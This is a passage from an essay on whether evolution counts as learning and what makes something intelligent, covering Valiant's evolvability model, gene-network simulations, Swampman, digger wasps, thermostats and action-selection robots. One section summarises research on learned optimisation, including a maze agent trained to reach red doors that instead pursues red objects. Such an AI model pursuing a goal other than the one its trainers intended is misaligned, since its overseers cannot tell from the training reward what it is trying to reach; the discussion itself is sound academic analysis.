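None of this explains how selection could produce anything complicated. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant wanted to know which mechanisms can evolve given realistic population sizes and numbers of generations. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning from examples.

His model fits a cell that has to switch on a protein in the right circumstances. There are n conditions, each of which holds (+1) or doesn't (−1). The ideal response to a combination of conditions x is f(x), which is +1 for "on" and −1 for "off", and the cell's actual response is r(x). The cell's performance is

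Perf(r) = Σ_x f(x) · r(x) · D(x),

where D(x) is how often the combination x occurs. A cell that always responds correctly scores 1, one that is right half the time scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose all combinations of conditions are equally common, and the protein should be on only when conditions 1 and 4 both hold. The cell currently switches it on whenever condition 1 holds. A mutation can add, drop or swap one condition.

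| Mutation | New rule: "on" when | Correct responses | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 holds | 75% | 0.5 |
| Add condition 2 | 1 and 2 hold | 75% | 0.5 |
| Swap 1 for 2 | 2 holds | 50% | 0 |
| Drop condition 1 | always | 25% | −0.5 |
| Add condition 4 | 1 and 4 hold | 100% | 1 |

The mutant that adds condition 4 does best and spreads. With n conditions there are only about n² possible mutants at each step, so a population of manageable size can include them all. Valiant proves that rules of this kind, which require every condition in a set to hold, can evolve from any starting point if all combinations are equally common.

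In his model, evolution is more restricted than ordinary learning because selection depends only on how many descendants an animal leaves. An animal that falls ill after eating red berries can connect the illness with the berries, but its number of descendants combines the effects of that meal with those of everything else in its life.

Some rules can't evolve under this restriction. Suppose the protein should be on whenever an odd number of the conditions 1, 3 and 4 hold. A cell that uses conditions 1 and 3 in the same way is right exactly half the time, and so is a cell that uses conditions 2 and 5. A nearly correct set therefore brings no advantage, and selection has nothing to favour until a mutant happens to hit the exact set. With 50 conditions there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets. A learner that can look at individual examples can find the set much more easily, because each example gives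 an equation, and 50 independent equations are enough to identify the set.

Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 that evolution in Valiant's model can do exactly what a learner can do with correlational statistical queries, as Kanade summarises in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (2011). Such a learner never sees an example and can only ask how well a candidate rule correlates with the right answers. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the result to an ideal response that shifts over time. Feldman also proved that, without some assumption about how often each combination of conditions occurs, evolution in Valiant's model can't reliably do noticeably better than chance at linear separators. These rules add up weighted conditions and compare the sum with a threshold, which is roughly what a single artificial neuron does.

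The limits depend partly on how one scores mistakes. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) allows responses of any strength between −1 and 1 and penalises the squared distance from the right answer. With this scoring, for any given distribution of conditions, everything learnable from statistical queries in general can evolve without performance ever having to drop. The "all of these must hold" rules can evolve whatever the distribution, but the odd-number rules still can't evolve. It isn't obvious which way of scoring is closer to real fitness, so the theory is better at showing what kinds of obstacle exist than at predicting which abilities a particular organism could evolve.

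### Gene networks that generalise

In Valiant's model, a population gets better at a particular task because selection favours doing well at it. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that evolution can also use past experience to direct its later course, as learning systems do. A trained neural network can handle new cases if they share regularities with the cases it was trained on. Evolution might similarly produce traits that help in new conditions, even though selection can't favour a trait for its future benefits.

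The proposal relies on genes switching one another on and off. Mutation can strengthen or weaken these connections, much as training changes the weights of a neural network, and useful changes spread. In the words of the World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), "gene networks evolve like neural networks learn". *Evolutionary Connectionism* more specifically equates selection on these connections with a form of reinforcement learning that learns correlations.

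In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested this in a simulation of insect-like creatures. Each creature has four body parts, such as front wings or antennae, and each part consists of four features. Each part has two correct configurations, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. The researchers defined a class of eight body plans that combine the same parts differently, but used only three as targets during evolution.

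A creature starts as an embryonic pattern of gene activity, which a network of gene interactions turns into an adult. The closer the adult is to the current target, the higher its fitness. Mutation changes the embryonic patterns and, in much smaller steps, the interactions. To find out what the interactions had retained, the researchers held them fixed, started development from random embryonic patterns and recorded the resulting adults.

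The outcome depended on how often the target changed. With a change every two generations, development settled on one compromise body plan that matched none of the three targets. With a change only every four million generations, it settled on the first target. With a change every 40,000 generations, it produced all three targets and, less often, three plans from the class that selection had never favoured.

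The researchers then followed a population whose target changed every 20,000 generations. The population's fit to the three past targets kept improving, but its fit to the whole class improved at first and then got worse. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, which happens when a system starts to memorise accidental details of its training examples. The team tried biological versions of the standard machine-learning remedies.

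Random noise in the targets helped a little, and so did a penalty on strong gene connections. An equal penalty on every connection, which favours networks with few connections, worked far better. Development then produced all eight plans after selection for only three. If the penalty was too high, the network retained nothing useful. With only three examples, some body parts occur together by chance. The equal penalty probably worked because it removed connections that only reflected these coincidences, while keeping those that held a part together.

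This is better evidence for the analogy than a similarity between equations, because learning theory predicted something about evolution that could have turned out false. But the researchers had designed a class in which the body parts vary independently, which suits sparse networks best. If hind wings were useful only together with front wings, the same penalty might do harm. A simulation can also show only what selection can do with such a network, not what it did in real insects.

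A possible real case comes from ants. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes how researchers induced several species of *Pheidole* to produce a caste of "supersoldiers" in the lab, which suggests that the ants had retained an unused developmental programme for 45 to 60 million years. This would be an impressive memory of an old form, but it wouldn't show that ants can generalise to a new one. The programme may also have survived because the same genes have other functions in the ant.

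### Random changes and calculated ones

Engineers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. They measure a network's error, calculate for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and move all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Selection can, on average, have much the same effect on a population without any such calculation.

Suppose a parent has many offspring, half of which differ from it by +0.1 in some trait and half by −0.1. The first half leave 1.05 descendants each and the second half 0.95. If the descendants resemble their parents, the average of the trait in the next generation is

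(1.05 × 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.005.

The shift in the average equals the variance of the offspring (0.01) times the slope of fitness (0.5). The mutations went equally in both directions, but the average moved towards higher fitness, and it would have moved further on a steeper slope.

Harper gives a similar result for the replicator equation. If each type's fitness is fixed, the types' shares of the population change in the direction that raises mean fitness fastest, given a particular way of measuring distance between populations. Mathematicians call this direction the natural gradient. Feldman's proof also depends on small steps towards a target. His algorithm repeatedly moves the current response slightly closer to the ideal one and cuts off any values outside the range −1 to 1. He compares this to projected gradient descent.

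The resemblance holds for small mutations in large populations, but the two processes need very different amounts of computation. For a network with a million weights, one backward calculation gives all million slopes. Testing a random variant gives only one number, its performance, so measuring the slopes one at a time takes a million variants.

Mani Hamidi of the University of Tübingen sees a deeper difference, between instruction and selection. He described it in a March 2026 talk, which Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* summarises. In instruction, an error or reward signal directs the learner's changes. In selection, a population produces variants without regard to what will succeed, and some persist. He classed supervised learning and reinforcement learning as instruction and evolution as selection.

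The host asked how this fits with the replicator equation, which can be written as gradient descent. Hamidi answered that both descriptions hold. Organisms within a niche compete and become fitter, while evolution as a whole keeps branching into new niches. Grass and grasshoppers come from the same process, but neither is a better solution than the other.

Reinforcement learning fits the category of instruction less well than Hamidi suggests. The cleaning robot's reward for turning right gave it no information about turning left, so it had to try both and repeat what was rewarded. This is quite close to selection among undirected variants. Hamidi also mentions the immune system, which produces a variety of antibodies within a single lifetime and evolves those that fit a germ new to the body. If either of these counts as learning, undirected mutation can't disqualify evolution.

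His point about niches is a better reason for caution. Under the rough definition, learning tends to improve a system's results. We can say what counts as an improvement for one population of bacteria exposed to one drug. But grass and grasshoppers, which evolved from a common ancestor, have no shared measure of success, so it is hard to say what life as a whole would have learned to do better. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) adds a complication by arguing that gene networks, metabolic networks and ecosystems can also adapt without any selection. If so, selection would in some cases only preserve adaptations that had already arisen in these networks.

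### What a lifetime adds

A mare that learns which plants make her ill doesn't pass this knowledge on in her genes. Her foal inherits the ability to learn such things but has to start again. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses this difference between inherited ability and learned knowledge in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, written when GPT-3 was new.

Byrnes describes the training of a program that plays Pac-Man. An outer algorithm repeatedly edits an inner one, and the inner one plays the game. It is tempting to compare the outer algorithm to evolution and the inner one to the brain. Byrnes prefers a different comparison:

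| In people | In machines |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that engineers write |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |

Evolution doesn't appear in the table because engineers take its place. Byrnes notes that people who face a hard question think it over rather than wait for their descendants to answer it. What they work out in the first few minutes changes how they think in the next few. Evolution can't help within a single problem because it takes at least one generation to change anything.

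Language models fit both comparisons to some extent. Engineers write the learning procedure, as in the table, but training also produces a network that can pick up new tasks from its context, much as evolution produced brains that learn. Byrnes concedes that GPT-3 learns, in a way, while it processes a text, but he doubts that this would be enough for a machine with general intelligence.

There is also a limit to how much a genome can pass on. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the arithmetic in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries 2 bits, and the total is 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A complete list of connections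 would therefore need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, even if every letter of it were about the brain.

Learning need not supply everything else, because a short rule can specify many connections. The instruction "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" fits on one line and is enough to wire a billion cells. Zador thinks that much of animals' behaviour comes from innate wiring, and that the genome holds compact rules for growing it. The genome's limited size may even help, as the penalty on connections did in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulation, because a short set of rules has no room for the accidental details of a few past environments.

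### Sutton and Karpathy on the newborn animal

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Richard Sutton said that animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trial and error. Nobody shows a squirrel the correct action for each situation, so in his view supervised learning doesn't occur in nature. He thinks researchers who want to understand intelligence should study the kinds of learning that do occur there.

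Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied that October in a blog post called *Animals vs Ghosts*. His example was a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it began by moving its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. Karpathy thinks evolution gives animals a powerful starting state through their DNA. In his view, much of what people call learning is maturation, and much of the rest adjusts something that already works. He compares the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, to a crude version of evolution, because both provide a starting point for later learning.

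Karpathy is probably right about running, given how soon piglets' gait settles. But Sutton could accept all of this and still say that the zebra can't inherit knowledge of where this year's water is. To that extent they are answering different questions. Karpathy's is about what an animal starts with, and Sutton's is about how it improves.

They do disagree about machines. If animals begin with so much, their learning by trial and error is a weak reason to build machines that start from nothing. But training on text is also a poor copy of evolution. At each step the model gets the correct next word and an exact measure of its error, which is instruction in Hamidi's sense. The text also records what people wrote, whether or not it worked for them. Karpathy partly concedes this when he calls language models ghosts rather than animals.

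In an interview with Patel later that month, he said he had no idea how DNA encodes the weights of a brain. By Zador's arithmetic, DNA can't encode each one separately, so a zebra must inherit something closer to a set of instructions for growing a network that already enables it to run.

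## Why an origin in learning does not settle what is intelligent

If evolution is a kind of learning, it is tempting to say that a newborn zebra's running is intelligent after all, because learning produced it in the zebra's ancestors. But evolution also produced the grass that the zebra eats. The argument against the tempting conclusion goes like this:

1. Natural selection is a learning process.
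2. Whatever a learning process shapes is a product of learning.
3. Natural selection shaped leaves and seashells.
4. So leaves and seashells are products of learning.
5. Leaves and seashells are not intelligent.
6. So a thing can be a product of learning without being intelligent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Hardly anyone would say that an empty shell on a beach is intelligent, and the argument needs only one such example. It therefore still holds even though some people might dispute the fifth premise in the case of leaves, which open and close their pores and turn towards the light.

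The second premise is easier to dispute. One could reasonably say that the snail's lineage did the learning and that the shell is only something the lineage produced, like an essay a student wrote. But the lineage of the zebra produced its spinal cord in the same way, so anyone who excludes the shell for this reason can no longer cite the zebra's ancestry as grounds for calling its running intelligent.

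Rejecting the first premise doesn't help much, because ordinary machine learning leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an engineer uses gradient descent to find the temperature at which a heater should switch off, gets 19.5 degrees, and builds a switch fixed at that temperature. Learning produced this switch just as it produced the frozen chess network, but the switch isn't intelligent.

None of this refutes the origin claim, that whatever is intelligent came about through learning. That claim makes learning necessary for intelligence, and the shell shows that it isn't sufficient. We need a further test to distinguish the zebra from the shell.

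### The bottle cap

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They also distinguish a system's purpose, which is what someone or something optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. In their example, a bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, because a designer searched through possible tools for one that would, but it has no goal because it doesn't search for anything itself.

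Hubinger and colleagues say that most organisms, such as plants, only carry out rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance. People also search for ways to reach their goals, so they can do things with no precedent in their evolution, such as building computers. This distinction concerns how a system works inside, because one can describe any behaviour as optimal for something. For example, a brick always gets full marks if it scores one point for doing whatever that brick does and zero otherwise.

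But being an optimiser isn't a good test of intelligence. A five-line program that searches a list of house prices for the lowest is an optimiser by this definition. A chess network that picks strong moves without searching through possible continuations may not be one. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to study AI safety, not to define intelligence, so these examples don't count against their definition.

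They also describe how an agent's goal can differ from the purpose it was trained for. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. It might learn to look for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would navigate skilfully to the furniture. Its training explains why it is good at mazes, but we can't tell from the reward alone what it is trying to reach.

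### A man without a past

To test whether intelligence requires an origin in learning, we need something that seems intelligent but has no such origin. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a possible case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and reduces Davidson, who is standing nearby, to his elements. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, has no ancestors and had no childhood, but he goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write articles on philosophy.

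Suppose Swampman solves a chess problem on his first evening that Davidson never saw. Legg and Hutter's measure gives him the same score as Davidson, because it depends only on how an agent acts in each environment. By the identity claim, he is also as intelligent as Davidson, because he can learn anything that Davidson could. Of the definitions and claims so far, the origin claim gives the clearest reason to call him unintelligent, which is only that he has no history.

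Davidson thought history did matter. He said that Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone, and that he has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. The philosopher Ruth Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984 and denied that it would have beliefs or intentions. Millikan (1996) explains in *On Swampkinds* that Davidson was concerned with Swampman's missing personal history, while she was mainly concerned with his missing evolutionary history.

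Part of Millikan's argument is about why generalisations work. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs get their genes from shared ancestors and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. She calls such a group a real kind. Davidson belongs to one real kind with other people, through descent, and to another with Swampman, through their identical structure. But no real kind narrower than "physical object" includes both Swampman and the rest of us, so she concludes that human psychology doesn't apply to him.

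Millikan also argues that nothing in Swampman has a function, because he has no history. Thinking is no more the function of his brain than making a good soup for cannibals is. He therefore can't use his brain correctly or incorrectly, and she concludes that he doesn't think at all. She adds that he is neither mentally quick nor slow, because these words compare someone with their own biological group, and he has none.

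This last point seems wrong. A comparison needs a reference group, but the thing being compared doesn't have to belong to it. We can say a horse is faster than any human. Similarly, an examiner could time Swampman on the chess problem and find that he solves it faster than nine people in ten.

Millikan has a better case about content, meaning what a thought is about. Suppose Swampman sees the sister of Davidson's wife in the garden and takes her for the wife. We would like to call this a mistake, but his dispositions alone don't show which woman his thought is about, because he is disposed to respond in exactly this way to the sister at that distance and in that light. Davidson's thought was about his wife because he had met her and learned to recognise her. Without some such history, it's hard to say what makes Swampman's response an error. In the chess problem, by contrast, whether his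 move forces mate doesn't depend on his past.

Millikan's view would also apply to intelligence if intelligence means achieving goals and only history can supply goals. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she argues that the purposes set by natural selection or learning mostly have quite definite content. But even a definite purpose isn't a goal, and an agent's present goal can differ from the purpose its history supplied. The agent in the maze looks for red things although training selected it for reaching doors, and some people decide not to have children although selection favours reproduction.

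Some accounts of goals also don't need history. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) describes one on which the object of a desire is the outcome that typically results from the desire and ends it. On this account, if Swampman is standing in cold water and wants to be on the dry bank, and his desire ends when he climbs out, he had a goal and achieved it.

Papineau nevertheless sides with Millikan about representation, the capacity of an inner state to stand for something in the world. He thinks a history of selection is the essence of representation, much as being H2O is the essence of water. The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that being H2O explains how water behaves, whereas a history of selection doesn't explain how a brain state works now. Papineau answers that an essence has to explain why certain features keep occurring together. Swallows, bats and dragonflies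 all have acute senses, large mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop because they faced similar selection pressures in catching flying insects. He thinks selection also explains why systems that represent the world share certain features, even though such systems evolved separately many times.

Papineau grants that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. If the same is true of intelligence, evolution might explain why good memory and fast learning often occur in the same animal, but we could still judge an animal's intelligence without knowing its ancestry.

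Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, makes a similar point with an imaginary experiment. Davidson goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman goes to another. Each team studies how its subject remembers and finds his way around, without knowing which of the two it has. Richmond argues that both teams would succeed equally well with the same methods. So explanations of these abilities don't depend on a history of selection, although an explanation of how the human brain evolved would.

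Millikan could answer that Swampman still doesn't belong to the same kind as humans. Richmond replies that his argument doesn't require Swampman to belong to it. Researchers study how toads hunt by showing them cardboard shapes. The shapes aren't real prey, but the experiment works as long as the toad responds to the same features it would use when hunting. In the same way, the Swampman case only has to show which facts an explanation depends on.

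*Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters, 2014) reports the common reply that a fictional creature is irrelevant to a theory about real organisms. Millikan doubts that Swampman is even possible, and mentions the biologists' objection that large molecules such as haemoglobin can't be formed simply by throwing their parts together. The reply protects the origin claim if it is only a generalisation about the intelligent things that actually exist, but not if it is a definition, because a definition also has to explain why the origin matters.

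### Could a species be intelligent?

If the shell isn't intelligent, perhaps the lineage that produced it is. The psychologist Jonathan Schull defended this idea for whole species in *Are species intelligent?* (1990), proposing that they process information and adapt so well that it may be scientifically fruitful to consider them intelligent. This standard is close to Carnap's test of fruitfulness, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether it sounds odd.

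It does require us to treat a species as one thing that can do something, but there are independent reasons to do so. Millikan recounts how the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is more like a single scattered individual than a class. An animal counts as a dog because dogs gave birth to it, not because it looks like one.

Schull compares species with intelligent organisms by using Sewall Wright's adaptive landscape, in which each possible combination of genes is a place on a map and its fitness is the height of the ground. Selection tends to move a population uphill, which is a problem if the way to a higher peak leads through a valley. Suppose the present design has a fitness of 1, a half-changed design 0.9 and a fully changed one 1.5. An engineer would accept the temporary loss. But under selection, the ratio of half-changed organisms to present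 ones falls by a tenth each generation, and after 50 generations it is about half a percent of what it was.

A species can sometimes reach a higher fitness peak even when the intermediate types are worse. Many species consist of small local populations, and in one of these a worse type may survive by chance long enough to produce a better one, which then spreads. Schull includes selection between local populations among the processes that make species adaptable. This widens the search but adds no foresight, because nothing in the species represents the higher peak before some organism reaches it. The cleaning robot with two estimates also lacks foresight, yet it finds its charger. Whether this lack matters depends on how much foresight intelligence requires.

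A bigger problem is identifying what a species' goal would be. In a forest, a tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more light and leaves more seeds, so height spreads. Once all the trees are 30 metres tall instead of 10, each gets about as much light as before but has to maintain another 20 metres of trunk. If the species' goal was to grow efficiently, it has done badly. If its goal is instead whatever selection brings about, the species can't fail, just as the brick can't fail to behave like a brick.

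One of the commentaries published with Schull's article, Albert Silverstein's *Natural teleology and species intelligence* (1990), discusses purpose in nature. Schull subtitled his response "Not a Yes or No Question", which seems the right approach. When a species of bacteria evolves resistance to a drug, we can say what counts as success, and the species achieves it over generations. This gives it a better claim to intelligence than a shell, but only at this task and on this timescale.

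### The wasp and the cricket

Literary Hub's *Instinct vs. Insight* points out that instincts can also seem farsighted although the animal may not understand the future. For decades, philosophers and computer scientists have illustrated this with the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, checks inside and then pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the check, she brings it back to the entrance and checks again. In the well-known version, the experimenter did this forty times and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

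In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre repeated the test forty times with one wasp, but when he tried it in another colony, the wasps began pulling the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later reported a wasp that did the same. A popular science book of 1931 described Fabre's wasp and the Peckhams' in a single paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, drew on that book in 1963 but left out the Peckhams' wasp, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others then repeated his version.

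The best data come from Jane Brockmann, who tested 31 wasps in a five-year study published in 1985. She moved each wasp's prey to 15 places around the entrance, one after another. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it by pulling the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. So the story is true of some wasps but wrong about wasps in general.

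The repetition may not be stupid either. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some go inside to turn round. Suppose a visit takes one minute and a blocked burrow would lose the wasp 600 minutes of work. The visit is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a blockage by more than one in 600. An animal that follows this rule will waste time when an experimenter keeps moving its prey, but that rarely happens.

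Breaking the loop doesn't prove that a wasp has understood the problem. The Peckhams' wasp pulled in her grasshopper after about four repetitions on each of two days, but took seven on the last day of the experiment. If she had learned that the visit was unnecessary, she should have needed fewer. Teschner's wasp number 91 is more impressive. Her caterpillar slid down a steep slope six times because she couldn't turn and grab it quickly enough. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, pulled it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned. This new method dealt with the specific reason the old one had failed.

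### What newly hatched chicks can do

Wild wasps may have had many experiences before anyone tests them, but researchers can control what chicks see from the moment they hatch. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving points of light. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like the body of a walking animal. They preferred these points even when the animal was a cat, so they hadn't inherited a picture of a hen.

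In *Arithmetic in Newborn Chicks* (2009), Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues reared chicks with five identical objects, to which the chicks became attached. At three or four days old, the chicks watched three of the objects disappear behind one screen and two behind another, and they tended to go to the screen that hid three. In a harder test, the researchers moved some of the hidden objects, one at a time and in full view, from one screen to the other. If five objects go behind the left screen and two then move to the right, the left screen still hides more, although the last movement was to the right. The chicks tended to choose the screen that hid more at the end. They had seen objects for a few days, but nobody had trained them to add or subtract.

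In *An Approach Through the Looking-Glass* (1986), the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put young chicks in a runway where a familiar food cup moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as far. If a chick walked 10 centimetres towards the cup, it ended up 10 centimetres farther from it, and if it walked 10 centimetres away, it ended up 10 centimetres closer. To eat, the chick had to walk away from the food. The chicks could not do this and kept chasing the cup even after a lot of practice.

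### Three possible tests

We could use flexibility as the further test and ask whether a system tries something else when its usual method fails. This would separate Wasp 91, which did, from a shell, which never does. But a machine that picks its actions by rolling dice is extremely flexible, and repeating the same action is sometimes best. Simple adaptation is also too common to separate the cases. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram points out that a fluid can carve a lasting pattern into a surface and that the pattern then affects how the fluid flows, so in a sense the fluid learns and remembers.

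The range of a system's goals doesn't work much better as a minimum requirement for intelligence. A chess network may play brilliantly even though it serves only one purpose, and a pocketknife serves many purposes without having any goals of its own. Range is more useful for comparing the breadth of intelligence among systems that we have some other reason to call intelligent.

Sensitivity to consequences separates the cases best. To test it, we change what an action leads to, give the system some way to find this out, and see whether it acts differently. A bottle cap does not act differently. The heater switch turns the heating on when the room is cold, but if someone reverses the wiring so that "on" cools the room, it stays on forever. Hershberger's chicks failed in much the same way. The cleaning robot with two estimates would eventually change direction if its charger moved, provided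 that it sometimes explored.

We have to apply this test to the thing we want to call intelligent. The consequences that shaped the leaf were consequences for its ancestors, since plants with worse leaves left fewer descendants. A population of bacteria passes the test over several generations, though a single bacterium in it may not. Swampman passes as easily as Davidson would, despite having no past. Things can pass to different degrees, and the test can't distinguish a clever program from Block's lookup table, whose designers could have stored a suitable response to every change.

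Intelligence also doesn't require trial and error. The chicks in the arithmetic test had never searched behind those screens for a different number of objects, so they couldn't have learned where to go from an earlier search.

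## Choosing actions without predicting their results

A system that responds to consequences may not predict anything when it picks an action. Many systems take in the present situation, apply a rule to it and act, and some do this very well.

### Feedback control

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference, which engineers call the error. In a simple version, the heating power is proportional to the error:

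heating power = k × (target − measured temperature).

Suppose the target is 20 degrees, it is 0 degrees outside, and the room loses 0.1 kilowatts for every degree it is warmer than outside. If the heater supplies k kilowatts for every degree below the target and k is 0.5, the room settles at about 16.7 degrees, where the heater supplies as much heat as the room loses. It can't settle at 20 degrees, because the heater would be off at that temperature. With a k of 5, the room settles at 19.6 degrees. But if the thermometer lags behind the air, a large k makes the temperature swing up and down, because the heater keeps running hard after the room is warm enough.

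A thermostat responds to an open window and a frosty night in the same way, so nobody has to list everything that might cool the room. But it can respond only after the temperature has changed. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby pointed out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the better it keeps the temperature steady, the less information it gets about the disturbances.

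Ashby also worked out how many different responses a regulator needs. In the table below, each entry is the change in temperature that a disturbance and a response produce together.

| Disturbance | Heat (+4) | Do nothing | Cool (−4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold draught (−4) | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| None | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Sunshine (+4) | +8 | +4 | 0 |

A regulator with all three responses can always keep the change at zero. Without the cooler, it can't do better than +4 when the sun shines, so at least two outcomes occur. If it can only do nothing, it counteracts none of the three disturbances.

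The general rule follows from the fact that no column contains the same outcome twice. As *Ashby Ch 11*, a set of notes on the book, explains, a regulator can hold the outcome constant only by changing columns in every row. Once it has used every column it must repeat one, and this lets in a new outcome. With r disturbances and c responses, there are therefore at least r/c outcomes. Twelve disturbances and three responses give at least four. In logarithms, where V stands for variety,

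V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts another term, K, for passive buffering. Thick walls, for example, absorb some disturbances before the regulator has to act.

The law gives only the minimum number of responses a regulator needs. It counts outcomes but doesn't measure how bad they are, and a regulator with a thousand responses can still choose the wrong one every time. So the law could be used in a definition of intelligence to specify how large a repertoire a system needs, but something else would have to explain how the system chooses from it.

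### Behaviours that compete

A thermostat regulates one quantity, but an animal has many needs. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, gives the example of a zebra that is short of food and water and can see a predator nearby. It could graze, walk to a water hole or stand still to avoid detection, but it can't do all three at once.

One solution is to decide in advance which behaviour overrides which. Rodney Brooks did this with a mobile robot at MIT, described in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). The robot had a ring of twelve sonars and three layers of control. The lowest layer treated every object the sonars detected as a source of repulsion that weakened with the square of the distance. It added up these forces, steered the robot away and stopped it if something was directly ahead. The second layer chose a new heading every ten seconds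 or so and adjusted it to avoid obstacles. The third looked for a corridor of free space and steered the robot down it.

A higher layer takes over by suppression, replacing a lower layer's message with its own for a set time. The lower layers keep running, so the robot still avoids obstacles when a higher layer is slow to produce an answer. With only the lowest layer switched on, the robot found an empty space and stayed there until something came near, and two people could herd it through doorways. It hit nothing in several hours of operation, although people near it took care to move slowly.

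A sonar error could lead the robot to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. Near the wall, the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of the wall almost cancelled out, and the robot got stuck. It started moving again only because Brooks had included a module that looked for a new corridor whenever the robot had been idle for a few seconds. This worked well, but a designer who relies on such remedies has to anticipate each way the robot can get stuck. Brooks didn't expect simple reactions to be enough for everything. His eight levels of competence include making maps and plans, but he had not yet built those levels.

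Pattie Maes, also at MIT, wanted the priorities to depend on the robot's situation and goals. Maes (1989), in *How to Do the Right Thing*, treats an agent as a collection of modules that activate and inhibit each other. In *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991), one module picks up a board. It requires a board within reach and an empty hand, and its expected effect is a board in the hand. At each step, the program does the following:

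1. It adds activation to modules whose conditions it observes and to modules that would achieve a current goal. It subtracts activation from modules that would undo a goal the robot has already achieved.
2. Modules that are ready to run pass activation forward to those they would make possible. Modules that aren't ready pass it back to those that could supply what is missing. Every module weakens those that would undo its own conditions.
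3. The program scales the activations to keep them within bounds.
4. It runs the most active module that is ready and above a threshold, and resets that module's activation to zero. If there is none, it repeats the process.

If the goal is a sanded board, "sand board" receives activation but can't run because the robot's hand is empty. It passes activation back to "pick up board", so the robot picks up the board first. Maes considers this a form of planning. It is a borderline case, because the designer has written down what each action should lead to, but the program only adds and subtracts activation until one module is selected, without ever working out a future situation.

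The outcome depends on five global parameters, which control things like how strongly goals count compared with what the robot observes. Maes found it hard to choose good values by hand, and the values didn't adapt when the task changed. She therefore added a second network of the same kind to adjust the first network's parameters while it ran.

### Tyrrell's simulated animal

Tyrrell tested such schemes in a simulated animal that had to eat, drink, keep clean, regulate its temperature, avoid predators and other dangers, sleep in its den and mate. He ran each mechanism 6,600 times across four versions of the environment and measured the animals' genetic fitness.

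| Mechanism | How it chooses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt and Payton, extended by Tyrrell | Each need raises or lowers the score of each action, and the highest total wins | 8.31 |
| Drives | The strongest need wins, and the animal does what suits that need | 6.23 |
| Hierarchical decision | One option wins at each level, from needs down to single actions | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | Pressure for a behaviour builds up until the animal carries it out | 2.71 |
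| Maes | Activation spreads between modules | 0.25 |

Tyrrell traced the low score of Maes's network to a feedback loop. Suppose an equally hungry and thirsty animal is standing at water and can see food in the distance. It can drink immediately, but it can't eat yet, so "eat" passes activation back to "approach food". That module is ready to run, so it passes activation forward to "eat", and the two keep strengthening each other. After at most five rounds, "approach food" has more activation than "drink", and the animal walks away from the water. Tyrrell tried several changes to the rules and many parameter settings, but none fixed the problem. Tyrrell (1994) repeats the criticism in *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*.

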